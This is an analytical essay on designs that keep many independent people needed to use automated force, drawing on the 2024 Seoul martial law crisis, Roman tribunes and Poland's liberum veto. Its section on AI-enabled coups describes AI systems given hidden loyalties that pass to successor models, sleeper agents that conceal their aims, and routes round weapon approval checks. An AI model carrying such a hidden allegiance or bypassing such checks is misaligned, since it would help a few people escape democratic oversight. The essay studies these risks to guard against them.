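# Designs that keep many people necessary for the use of automated force

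## Why force has needed many people, and what automation changes

Automated force means weapons, robots and policing systems that do work soldiers and police officers once did. A government that buys such systems can still deliberately keep people in the process. It can require several officers to approve an attack, split command between separate bodies, or keep crews aboard vehicles that could run without them. These designs aim to create a distributed veto, which means that nobody can use force unless several independent people cooperate, so enough refusals stop it. Until recently nobody had to design such a veto, because a ruler who wanted to clear a square or lock up a rival needed other people to do it, and they could refuse.

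An order to occupy a parliament passes through many people. A general gives it to colonels, staff officers turn it into a plan, clerks find the trucks, controllers clear the airspace, technicians keep the radios working, and a sergeant has to tell a private to grab somebody by the arm. Any of them can refuse. Open refusal is risky, so people more often delay by asking for the order in writing, questioning its purpose, or taking a slower road, or they leak the plan to someone who can stop it. Hardly any of them has a formal say in whether the operation goes ahead, but they have power over it because it cannot happen, or cannot happen in time, without their work.

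### Seoul, December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol, then president of South Korea, declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, after a long fight with the opposition-controlled legislature. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), the Constitutional Court found that he sent troops to the National Assembly, told the army's special warfare commander and others to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people in there", and called the national police chief six times. The police chief then ordered a complete blockade of the building. Meanwhile the defense minister told a counterintelligence commander to locate 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders, for possible arrest. The lawmakers' one remedy was the Assembly's constitutional power to demand an end to martial law, which it could use only if enough members got into the chamber to vote.

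Several of the people Yoon relied on stalled or did not cooperate, as the legal scholar Yoomin Won describes in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025). Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to clear the army's helicopters to cross Seoul's airspace because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. This delayed the troops by 40 minutes, and they landed at 23:40. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had been ordered to bring the lawmakers out, told his soldiers not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. At the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to seizing the election commission's servers. A legal officer in the Army's 1st Corps reported that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was illegal, and the corps sent no troops, although other corps did. The deputy head of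 the intelligence service, whom Yoon telephoned personally, did not help with the arrests.

At 01:02 the members who had got in, some of them over the wall, voted 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law, according to the Wikipedia article *2024 South Korean martial law crisis*. Martial law ended at 04:30.

Colonel Kim's delay cannot explain the result alone, because the helicopters still landed 82 minutes before the vote. Armed soldiers stood at the building for more than an hour and did not use the violence needed to empty the chamber. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to the resistance of citizens and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Some of the restraint came from above, though. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* recounts that the trial court, which sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February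 2026, counted in his favor that the plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force. That ruling is under appeal. A more forceful and better-prepared attempt would have put the same officers under much more strain.

The formal checks look weaker than the informal ones. South Korean law requires the Cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law. In November 2026 the Supreme Court found that the Cabinet meeting that night was little more than a formality and could not have constrained Yoon, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. An Assembly vote to lift martial law also depends on others to carry it out. In 1952 an earlier president ignored such a resolution, according to a column on the constitutional-law blog ICONnect. Soldiers, police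 and officials accepted the 2024 vote.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

If software did the work of the colonels, the helicopter crews and the legal officers, this sort of stalling would disappear unless somebody built it back in. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest version of that argument. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by one person or a small group who use AI in place of human supporters.

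They start from the dependence described above. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and this spreads power around. They then assume future AI that outdoes the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers entirely. They did not claim that the systems of April 2025 could do this, but noted that many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years and that others disagreed. Given such AI, they see three ways a leader could escape the need for supporters.

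A leader could openly staff an army or a ministry with AI that is loyal to him, meaning that its developers trained it to put his instructions first. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that military systems obey him. There is also a real technical difficulty, because laws, orders and ethical norms conflict and somebody must decide in advance what a machine does when they do. In one scenario, a military buys robots during a confrontation with a rival, trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, and never settles which comes first. In some circumstances those robots would carry out an illegal order.

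AI systems can also be secretly loyal. The paper's main concern here is executives at leading AI companies. Once AI systems do a company's research, an executive could instruct them to give the next model a hidden allegiance, and that model could do the same to its successor, until a later model runs military equipment that has passed its security tests. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until a chosen moment. But the paper describes the deception in such models as basic and easy to discover, and acknowledges that detection will improve too. The danger depends a good deal on whether deception or detection improves faster, which nobody knows.

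The remaining way is exclusive access to the strongest AI. A handful of people who had it could hack the autonomous weapons a state already fields. They could also design and build their own force, which would require no prior military automation and no human workers who might reveal the plan. The paper predicts that access will narrow because training costs are rising, because a project that automates its own research may pull far ahead, and because governments may merge projects for security. Automation within each project would also leave fewer people with access to the best models.

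These mechanisms reinforce one another. An obedient AI workforce inside a company would make it easier to plant hidden loyalties elsewhere, and a president with sole use of a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army. The argument also applies to a partly automated army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening, so a military could keep nine in ten of its soldiers and still be vulnerable to a coup if all its machines obeyed one person.

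Armed forces would accept this, the argument goes, because of rivalry. A military that fears falling behind will field systems before vetting them and dismiss talk of coups as speculative. Current events bear most directly on this part of the argument. The Government Accountability Office, a US congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported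 in December 2026 on the next steps toward a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before. This is good evidence of haste, but it doesn't show that machines have taken over the jobs in which a refusal would matter. The rest of the argument is still a chain of conditionals illustrated with invented scenarios.

### Humans in the loop and on the loop

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version had "human operator", but that the new one defines an operator as a person, so the meaning has hardly changed.

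In looser terms, a weapon has a human in the loop if a person must start each attack, and a human on the loop if the machine selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the first phrase to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and the second to operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

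The same machine can move between these categories. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can fly the whole mission and the operator can step in. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. The drone stays in that category partly because of a choice of procedure, and both procedures and the policy behind them are easy to change. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that any head of the Pentagon could rescind the Directive at any time. In mid-2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days.

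Neither phrase specifies how many people must agree. A single operator chosen by the leader satisfies "human in the loop." The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does require three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. But they approve the weapon, not each use of it, and the guidelines aim chiefly to prevent unintended attacks rather than deliberate ones, such as a commander's attack on his own parliament.

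Much of the confusion about human control comes from failing to distinguish a human who must act, a human who may object, and a machine that its developers have trained to refuse. If a human must act, no force is used until that person does. Colonel Kim was in this position, since the helicopters could not lawfully cross Seoul without his approval. If a human may only object, the attack goes ahead unless that person does so in time. The military lawyers in Seoul could object, and their objections worked where a commander listened. A human on the loop is in the same position but has less time. If the operator loses the radio link or looks away for ten seconds, the attack proceeds as if the operator had consented. A machine that refuses illegal orders may be well worth having, but it does not increase the number of people a ruler must win over, and it will keep refusing only as long as whoever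 controls its training allows it to.

### Two tests, and the case against many vetoes

Any design can face two questions. How small a group can still use force? And does a legitimate use of force remain possible?

The minimal sufficient coalition is the smallest group able to make an action happen by any route, including overrides, updates and repairs. It can be smaller than the group the written rule requires. Suppose five officers must approve before a drone squadron can fire, but one maintenance engineer can install software that skips the check. The smallest group is then that one engineer. The written rule also overstates how many people are needed if a president can dismiss the five officers in an evening and appoint five friends.

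The second question is needed because a design could satisfy the first and still leave a country defenseless. Requiring a thousand citizens to consent before each shot would protect a country from coups but leave it helpless against missiles. Defense officials take the danger of delay seriously. Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and called for legal reviews within 10 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum concerns permission to field equipment, not to fire it, but delay matters even more when a drone is approaching. People who worry about coups also accept this concern. According to the Forethought policy post, safeguards may slow adoption, and protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign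 competition.

Vetoes can also be misused. The officers who stalled in Seoul were resisting an unconstitutional order, but an officer corps that dislikes an elected government can stall its lawful orders in the same way. Requiring a certain number of people to take part allows both kinds of stalling.

One objection is that human enforcers have often obeyed tyrants. In South Korea in 1980, Chun Doo-hwan used martial law to suppress dissent during the Gwangju Uprising, a mass protest for democracy, as Improve the News' *South Korea's 2024 Martial Law Crisis* recounts. Won, who celebrates the officers of 2024, admits that people lower down the chain of command have often carried out the worst atrocities on orders from the top. Many people complied in 2024 too. The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, was unwilling to arrest lawmakers, by Won's account, but he and the Seoul police chief posted about 300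 officers around the Assembly's entrances. The Constitutional Court removed Cho for carrying out orders he knew were unlawful, according to Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*. Five senior military commanders received sentences of nine to 18 years in September 2026, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* (2026) reports.

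This objection is correct but incomplete. Human enforcers offer a chance of refusal, though sometimes a poor one, while machines would obey their controller almost without fail. A would-be ruler who depends on people has to choose, brief and trust collaborators, any of whom may talk, and he cannot know beforehand which colonel will query the flight plan. The objection does show that involving many people is not enough by itself. In Seoul it also helped that those who stalled worked in several organizations, because Yoon could hardly have found and replaced them all between 10:30 p.m. and 1 a.m.

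## How many people must agree, and how independent they must be

The designer of a distributed veto must first choose how many people get a say over the use of force and how many of them have to agree before it goes ahead. Under a k-of-n rule, an action needs approval from at least k of n designated people, called holders. For example, three of five officers might have to turn their keys. The rule fails if enough holders approve a wrongful order, such as one to storm a parliament, or if too few approve a legitimate one because some are asleep, out of radio contact or stubborn. Raising k makes wrongful approvals rarer but blocked legitimate orders more common.

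Cryptographers worked on a peaceful version of this problem in the 1970s. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, considered a company that signs its checks with a secret digital key. Giving every executive a copy of the key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to cooperate on every check is safe but inconvenient. Shamir proposed splitting the key so that any three executives can sign together but no two can.

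The key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis. For a three-signature rule the curve is a parabola, and each executive gets one point on it. Three points determine a parabola, so any three executives can combine theirs to find the key. Two points leave every height equally possible (Shamir uses modular arithmetic to make this exact), so two conspirators learn nothing about the key. If the company issues five points, it can still sign after losing two, and someone who steals two cannot sign.

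### Five holders, worked through

Suppose five people are responsible for approving orders to a squadron of armed drones. Each has a 0.3 probability of approving a wrongful order and a 0.95 probability of being available and willing to approve a legitimate one. Both figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often officers approve unlawful attacks. Assume for now that the five decide independently.

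Under a three-of-five rule, there are ten ways to pick exactly three approvers, each with a probability of 0.3³ × 0.7², or 1.3%, for a total of 13.2%. Exactly four approvers adds 2.8%, and all five adds 0.24%, so 16.3% of wrongful orders get through. The same calculation with 0.95 in place of 0.3 shows that 99.9% of legitimate orders get through.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Wrongful orders that pass | Legitimate orders that pass | Wrongful orders that pass if the five act as one half the time |
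|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2% | nearly 100% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 47.2% | nearly 100% | 38.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 99.9% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 97.7% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 77.4% | 15.1% |

When holders decide independently, requiring five approvals instead of four cuts the rate of wrongful approvals by about three percentage points but blocks another fifth of all legitimate orders.

Requiring every keyholder to take part can block a decision even when nobody objects. In 2025 the IACR, the professional association for cryptographers, who design such systems, ran an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key, and reading the results required all three parts. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts that one trustee lost his part and the association had to void the election. The vote was for seven posts and had taken a month, according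 to heise online's *WTF*. For the rerun, the association required only two of the three parts.

Unanimity also gives each holder a personal veto. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on bodies that could veto dangerous research, warns against leaving that power with one individual, who may use it out of bias, politics or institutional self-interest. Aarne and Petrie (2025) identify another drawback in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which discusses a proposed security processor for AI chips whose rules could change only if every state in a set of major states signed. They argue that a larger and more varied set of signatories protects better against abuse, but that agreement takes longer and the state least worried about a danger decides whether there will be a rule against it.

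A majority rule helps only if each holder would probably refuse a wrongful order. If each holder's chance of going along is 0.6 instead of 0.3, which is not far-fetched given how often soldiers have obeyed tyrants, a three-of-five rule passes 68% of wrongful orders. A single officer would pass 60%. A five-of-five rule would still pass only 8%.

### Five people who act as one

The last column of the table allows for holders who don't decide separately. Suppose one person appointed all five, or can put pressure on them, and half the time they act as a single person who approves a wrongful order with probability 0.3. Under three-of-five, the probability of wrongful approval is then half of 30% plus half of 16.3%, or 23.2%. Under five-of-five, it rises from 0.24% to 15.1%, roughly sixty times as high.

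Independence matters more than the number of holders, so adding holders does not fix this. Even if ten holders must all agree, 15.0% of wrongful orders still pass, because half the time the holders act as one, and those cases alone contribute 15%. By contrast, two people who decide independently and must both agree pass 9% of wrongful orders and 90% of legitimate ones.

Real arrangements can require fewer independent people to agree than they appear to. The textbook *Cryptography* repeats a 1992 report in *Time* magazine that Russia controlled its nuclear weapons by a two-out-of-three rule among the president, the defense minister and the defense ministry. If this old, second-hand report is accurate, a minister who commanded his ministry could have met the threshold without the president. Splitting a vote among more people does not always make the decision more independent either. Aarne and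 Petrie consider giving each state several representatives who could vote differently, but expect that states would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc.

### The smallest group that can act

Now add an emergency override that any one of the five can use alone. Governments often have good reasons for overrides, but this one turns three-of-five into one-of-five. If the holders decide independently, the chance that at least one of them will go along with a wrongful order is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A single trusted officer with no colleagues at all would have gone along only 30% of the time. The override is worse because a leader can keep asking until somebody agrees. (If the five act as one half the time, the figure is 57%, since he then has fewer separate people to try.)

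An override is at least visible in the rulebook. The minimal sufficient coalition counts every route, so it can also take in people the rulebook never mentions. For the drone squadron, a designer might sketch the routes like this:

- Normal order: any three of the five holders → the drones fire. Three people.
- Lost keys: the officer who replaces lost keys → gives himself three new ones → the drones fire. One person.
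- Software update: a programmer and the colleague who signs off updates → install a version that skips the approval step → the drones fire. Two people.
- Repair: a depot technician → puts a drone into a test mode that needs no approvals → that drone fires. One person.
- Dismissal: the official who appoints the holders → replaces three of them with friends → the drones fire. Four people, though only one of them has to make up his mind.

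The minimal sufficient coalition here is one person, the officer who replaces keys, and requiring more key holders to agree does not change that. Suppose the officer and each holder would independently go along with a wrongful order with probability 0.3. If three of five holders must agree, 41% of wrongful orders get through by one route or the other. If all five must agree, 30% still do, and adding more holders cannot bring it below 30%. A system with several routes is slightly weaker than its weakest route, because a plotter who fails on one can try another.

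A threshold scheme can easily let one person act alone. In Shamir's example, a company's signing key is shared as points on a curve, and any three points are enough to sign. If the president gets three points, each vice-president two and each executive one, the president can sign alone, even though the threshold is still three points. The scheme also needs what cryptographers call a dealer, who chooses the key and hands out the points. A dealer who keeps a copy of the key can sign alone.

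Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, give a formal method for listing the routes to an action. Their simplest example is a device that produces digital signatures. Normally one party sends the command and another controls the gate that accepts or refuses it, so both must cooperate. A third party maintains the device and can install maintenance firmware and sign alone. A signature can therefore come from the sender and gatekeeper together or from the maintainer alone, and each group needs all its members. Wu, Wang and Zhang also analyzed their own company's protocol and found that the normal route needed five independent parties, while a route that replaced a digital certificate needed three.

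Their paper is a preprint from a security company in Chengdu and has not been peer reviewed. Its cases are theoretical models that aren't based on observations of deployed systems, and its method only finds routes that the analyst has thought to list. But the central idea is much older than the paper. It is a computer security principle called separation of duty, which divides a sensitive task so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise it. Clark and Wilson built this principle into a model for commercial systems in 1987. Wu and colleagues mainly add the requirement to count updates, key recovery and repairs along with the normal procedure.

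The obvious fix is to put every route under the same rule, so that three of the five holders must approve a replacement key or a software update. But if three holders lose their keys in the same fire, the remaining two cannot authorize new ones. Aarne and Petrie face the same problem with their chips, which would lock down if the states failed to agree on new rules before the old ones expired. To avoid that, they consider letting fewer states, perhaps only one, extend the old rules. A state could then agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the looser ones for its own data centers, so a route meant to keep legitimate work going would let it bypass the normal approvals.

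### What makes a holder independent

Wu and colleagues count two parties as one if they share administration, updates, keys or organizational control. In one of their examples, a payment needs two approvals out of three, but a single identity service can reset all three approvers' credentials, so in effect one party approves. They ask whether a party that might defeat a safeguard can change its rule, supply everything it accepts, switch it off while the system still works, or go around it. They wrote these questions for machines, but the questions apply fairly well to people. There is little evidence on which personal circumstances matter most, so a designer has to reason from the questions and from cases like Seoul.

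Appointment and tenure probably matter most, because a leader who can replace holders can change the outcome without changing the rule. If he can dismiss each refuser once and try a replacement who is just as likely to approve, each seat approves a wrongful order 51% of the time, and a three-of-five rule passes 52% of such orders instead of 16%. These figures assume he picks replacements at random. In practice he would pick people likely to approve, so the rule would pass even more. Different bodies should therefore appoint different holders, for fixed terms that nobody can cut short at short notice. An empty seat should count as a refusal, and whoever filled the seat should name deputies in advance so that a vacancy doesn't block a legitimate order.

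Pay has a similar but slower effect. A holder whose salary, pension or next promotion depends on the commander has a reason to guess what the commander wants. Promotion may well matter more than salary to a career officer, which is a reason to choose some holders who are near the end of their careers or outside the service.

Dependence on shared information is easier to overlook. Five honest holders who read the same briefing can all be wrong together, and whoever writes it controls the information they use to decide. An AI system that summarizes the situation for all five creates the same problem. Like Colonel Kim in Seoul, a holder must be able to ask what an order is for. Each holder also needs a source that the person giving the order doesn't control, such as a separate intelligence service or a legal adviser who reports to someone else. Better information alone won't fix the separate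 problem of holders who stop using their own judgment.

Holders in different buildings, and preferably different organizations, are harder to round up. A squad of soldiers can detain five people in one command post in a minute. Distance also makes holders harder to reach for a legitimate order, particularly when an enemy is jamming communications, so it lowers both the 0.95 and the 0.3 in the example.

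Party affiliation has the sharpest trade-off. Holders who all belong to the president's party are likely to move together, while holders from a rival party may refuse his legitimate orders out of spite or honest disagreement. If two of the five holders are from a rival party and approve only 10% of his wrongful orders and half of his legitimate ones, while the other three behave as before, a three-of-five rule passes 6.7% of wrongful orders, down from 16.3%, and still passes 96% of legitimate ones. A five-of-five rule passes only 21% of legitimate orders, which would make an air defense unit useless. A designer who wants holders from opposing parties therefore has to accept a threshold below unanimity.

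## Unanimity or a single objection: what Rome and Poland show

The probabilities in the five-officer example are invented, but two real states had rules that let one person block government action. In the Roman Republic, a single tribune could halt a consul's order. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single member of parliament could end the session and undo all its work. Rome conquered the Mediterranean during the more than four centuries it kept its rule. The Commonwealth gave up its rule after 139 years, and its neighbors finished dividing the country four years later.

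### How a Roman tribune blocked an order

After driving out their last king, the Romans avoided giving one man his power again. Matsusaka (2026), reviewing recent historical work on the republic, reports that voters elected two or more magistrates to each office, for fixed terms and generally without re-election. The two consuls, who held the highest regular office, served for one year with equal power, and either could cancel the other's orders.

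By tradition, Rome's tribunes date from a protest in 494 BC, when the plebeians, the citizens outside the old patrician families, walked out of the city over debt and refused to return until they had officials of their own. There were eventually ten tribunes. Theodor Mommsen's nineteenth-century history, reproduced on the website Ellopos, explains that a tribune could cancel any magistrate's order, as one consul could cancel the other's, if he objected in time and in person. If a consul's attendants seized a debtor, the debtor called for help, and a tribune came and forbade the arrest. At first a tribune could only forbid an act against a plebeian at the moment it happened, according to EBSCO's *Plebeian tribunate*. He therefore could not spend a whole night outside the city, and he had to keep his doors open at all times.

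A tribune had no soldiers. Officials obeyed him because the plebeians, who made up much of the city, had all sworn, for themselves and their descendants, to protect the tribunes and avenge any harm to them. An official who wanted to ignore a veto had to push past the tribune, and laying hands on a tribune was a capital crime. According to Mommsen, the plebeians' own officials judged that crime, so the magistrates could not drop the case.

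This protection did not extend to an army on campaign. Polybius, a Greek historian who lived in Rome in the second century BC, wrote in *The Histories*, Book 6 that in the city the consuls commanded every magistrate except the tribunes. Once a consul had marched out, he seemed to have absolute authority, although he still needed the support of the Senate and the people. The other consul was usually away with an army of his own. When the two shared an army, they commanded on alternate days, so each could act on his own day without the other being able to stop him. They did this before the battle of Cannae in 216 BC. By the ancient accounts, one consul wanted to avoid fighting on open ground, but the other gave battle on his own day and Hannibal destroyed the army.

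The Romans could also suspend the arrangement in an emergency, usually a military one, by having a consul name a dictator at the Senate's request. The dictator had a deputy but no equal colleague, and he had to give up the office within six months. Romans appointed dictators dozens of times before 202 BC, and no dictator in that period used the post to seize the state.

### How the Roman block failed

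Any tribune could also block his colleagues. As Mommsen puts it, a "no" outranked a "yes", so one tribune's veto held even if the others opposed it. Anyone who wanted to stop a tribune's bill therefore needed to win over only one of the other nine. In *Ab urbe condita*, Livy recounts how patricians did this in the fourth century BC to two tribunes who wanted debt relief and a consulship for plebeians. The two complained that the tribunes' power "was shattering itself by their own veto", then used their own vetoes to block elections, by Livy's account for five years. Livy wrote more than three centuries later, and modern historians doubt that the elections were blocked for that long.

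In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to redistribute public land that rich men had occupied, and his fellow tribune Marcus Octavius vetoed the bill. Tiberius asked the assembly to vote Octavius out of office. According to Plutarch's life of Tiberius, he stopped the vote when 17 of the 35 voting groups had gone against Octavius, and begged Octavius to give way. Octavius refused, the next group voted against him, and he lost his office. The land bill then passed. Nobody had removed a tribune this way before, but no text forbade it, because Rome never had a written constitution, as the historian John North notes in *Constitution of the Roman Republic*. Tiberius had a fair case that one man was frustrating the voters who had elected them both, but he had also shown that a majority could remove a tribune for using the veto. Later that year a crowd led by senators clubbed Tiberius to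 death, although tribunes were supposed to be protected from violence.

The army posed a different problem, since no tribune could forbid a march on the city. Sulla was consul in 88 BC and about to lead a profitable war in the east when the assembly, at a tribune's urging, gave the command to his rival Marius. Sulla marched his legions on Rome instead. According to the historian Appian, all but one of his senior officers deserted him because they would not lead an army against their own country. The soldiers went anyway, because they feared that Marius would take other men to the war and its plunder. The officers were the people best placed to refuse, but their refusals did not stop the march because the men below them wanted to go.

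In 82 BC Sulla won a civil war and became dictator with no time limit. He cut back the powers of the tribunes, some of whom had worked with generals to push laws through, according to World History Encyclopedia. The tribunes regained their powers within about a decade, but in 49 BC the Senate's leaders overrode two who were protecting Julius Caesar's interests, and Caesar used their treatment as a reason to invade Italy. He later became dictator for life. In 23 BC Augustus, Rome's first emperor, permanently took the powers of a tribune without holding the office, so the emperor held the right to block officials who worked for him.

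Historians disagree about how far Roman politics followed rules. Sandberg, in *Re-constructing the Political System of Republican Rome*, recalls that Henrik Mouritsen called Andrew Lintott's standard book on the constitution "unashamedly old-fashioned". If custom and the standing of the great families did much to hold the republic together, the formal veto explains less of its long life.

### Poland-Lithuania and the *liberum veto*

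The Commonwealth's parliament, the Sejm, consisted of an elected king, a Senate and a chamber of deputies whom the nobles chose in local assemblies. Choińska-Mika explains in *Zgoda wszystkich czy arytmetyka?* that the deputies argued until opponents were persuaded or agreed to keep quiet, and that they weighed opinions rather than counting votes. A single protest didn't necessarily stop a decision.

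Consensus of this sort worked fairly well. Czapliński (1970), in *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research*, counted 69 Sejms between 1572 and 1652, of which only 11 ended without passing laws. In theory, a firm objection to one law annulled all the laws of that Sejm, but deputies often ignored this rule. A diary of the 1611 session describes them reading out the bills at the close, tearing up those that somebody opposed, and finishing at two in the morning with 140 laws.

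The change came on 9 March 1652. The law limited a Sejm to six weeks, though sessions regularly ran over, and this one had. Władysław Siciński, deputy for Upita in Lithuania, protested against a further extension and left. Hardly anyone noticed until another deputy objected and reminded the chamber of the protest. The marshal, who chaired the debates, suspended business and sent people to find Siciński, without success. After nearly two days the marshal closed the Sejm, and no laws passed. According to a contemporary account printed by the Polish publisher GWO, a burdensome tax decree prompted the protest.

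Choińska-Mika points out that Siciński had a respectable legal case, because the extension was unlawful. Dąbrowski (2003), in *Zasada jednomyślności w rozwoju polskiego parlamentaryzmu do roku 1652*, doubts that this was the first true *liberum veto* (the right of one deputy to break a Sejm), since Siciński only declined to prolong the session. The wider right took shape in the 1660s, when supporters of Jerzy Lubomirski, a magnate whom the Sejm had condemned, insisted for his sake that the chamber respect an individual protest at any stage. In 1669 a deputy broke a Sejm in its fifth week, before its legal term had run out.

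Zielińska's *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej* gives the number of broken Sejms by reign. The figures for Augustus II come from the military-history blog Weapons and Warfare, a weaker source.

| King | Sejms called | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Sigismund III, 1587–1632 | 37 | 6 |
| Władysław IV, 1632–1648 | 15 | 3 |
| John Casimir, 1648–1668 | 20 | 7 |
| Michael, 1669–1673 | 6 | 4 |
| John III, 1674–1696 | 12 | 6 |
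| Augustus II, 1697–1733 | 18 | 10 |

Czapliński counts five failures under Sigismund III, not six, but failures became more common over time on either count. Before 1648 about one Sejm in six broke up, and between 1648 and 1696 nearly one in two did. Under Augustus III (reigned 1733–1763), only one Sejm passed any laws. In all, 53 of about 150 sessions failed between 1573 and 1763, according to the Wikipedia article *Liberum veto*.

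Deputies seldom acted alone. Magnates, the great landowners, used poorer nobles who were their clients to wreck any Sejm that might strengthen the king or a rival faction. After 1709 Russia, with help from Prussia, took over as what Zielińska ironically calls the veto's caring guardian. Foreign courts bribed deputies and encouraged the nobles' fear that the king wanted absolute power.

The state needed the Sejm's consent to raise taxes, so when a veto broke up a Sejm, there was no new money for soldiers. But the veto was only one reason the army was small. In 1717 a Sejm watched by Russian troops, in which hardly anyone was allowed to speak, limited the army to 24,000 men, and fewer served. The veto then made this limit very hard to lift. By 1740 Prussia, with a much smaller population, had about 80,000 soldiers.

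The Sejm could legally avoid the veto by meeting as a confederation, which let it decide by majority. A confederation was an armed league of nobles sworn to pursue a grievance until they got justice, and Polish custom treated it as lawful resistance, not rebellion. When reformers planned to use one against the veto in the 1740s, Poland's neighbors threatened war. But Russia accepted confederations that served its own ends, and in 1773 it had the Sejm meet as one so that no deputy could block the treaties handing over a third of the country's people to Russia, Prussia and Austria. Unable to veto, a deputy named Tadeusz Rejtan lay down in a doorway to try to stop the other deputies. The Sejm that sat from 1788 to 1792 was also a confederation. It voted to raise the army to 100,000 men, and its constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto.

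### Did the veto ruin the Commonwealth?

Władysław Konopczyński's study of 1918 established the view that the veto was a constitutional aberration that helped destroy the state, and schools taught this for a century. More recent historians have softened this judgment. Lewandowska-Malec (2025), in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto*, blames wars that the kings started for dynastic reasons, and plague, which by the estimate she cites killed up to 60% of the population. She also thinks the nobles had good reason to fear their kings, several of whom tried to fix the succession during their own lifetimes. In her view the marshal was right to take an objection seriously in 1652, but he should not have honored one from a man who had left. A debate that aims at general agreement cannot work if the objector isn't there to be persuaded.

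One purpose of the veto was to guard against royal bribery. The king had estates and offices to give away, and Czapliński concluded from studying about twenty Sejms that a king could nearly always buy a majority, as Robert Walpole later did in Britain. Buying every deputy was much harder. After 1652 the nobles reasoned that the lone objector might be the only deputy the king had failed to corrupt.

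The veto may also have kept the peace between religions. Roháč (2008), in *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic*, argues that this was its main effect, in a century when other countries were fighting religious wars. In 1661 the Calvinist magnate Bogusław Radziwiłł forced the Sejm to withdraw a measure against the Arians, a small Protestant sect, by threatening to end its session. But the Sejm had already ordered Arians in 1658 to convert or leave, so the protection was patchy. Li, Roland and Xie (2023), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, use a formal model to reach a related conclusion, that in a badly divided society only an individual veto against persecution removes the risk of violent struggles for control of the government. Roháč thinks unanimity was unwarranted in matters of defense, although he doubts that the veto alone could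 have brought the state down.

The protection also covered only people who could vote. Nobles were at most a tenth of the population, and they used their liberty partly to keep peasants in serfdom. Bet On It's *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule* describes how John C. Calhoun, the American senator who defended slavery, later cited Poland as proof that government by unanimity could work.

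The veto cannot fully explain the Sejm's failure, because the Sejm had worked for generations under a similar custom of consensus. The difference was that powerful people now wanted it to fail. The veto still mattered, since the Sejms that escaped it by forming confederations passed major reforms in 1764 and again from 1788, and Russia would hardly have spent money and threatened war to preserve a rule that did nothing. Most likely, the magnates and Russia supplied the motive for obstruction, and the veto made obstruction very easy.

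### What a designer can take from these cases

Two cases cannot establish a general law. Nobody can know how eighteenth-century Poland would have fared under majority voting, and Rome differed from Poland in size, wealth, neighbors and much else. Both cases also involve extreme rules, under which one refusal could block a decision or, in the Polish confederations, a bare majority could decide. They provide little evidence about a rule such as three of five. The Sejm's veto also fell mostly on laws and taxes, whereas a distributed veto over force would apply to particular attacks, which makes a tribune stopping an arrest the closer parallel.

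With those reservations, the scope of an objection looks at least as important as how many people can make one. A tribune who forbade an arrest stopped only that arrest, and the deputies of 1611 tore up only the contested bills. After 1652, one objection could end the whole session and cancel its work, including the army's pay. An officer who refuses to approve a strike should be able to stop that strike without halting the air force's other operations.

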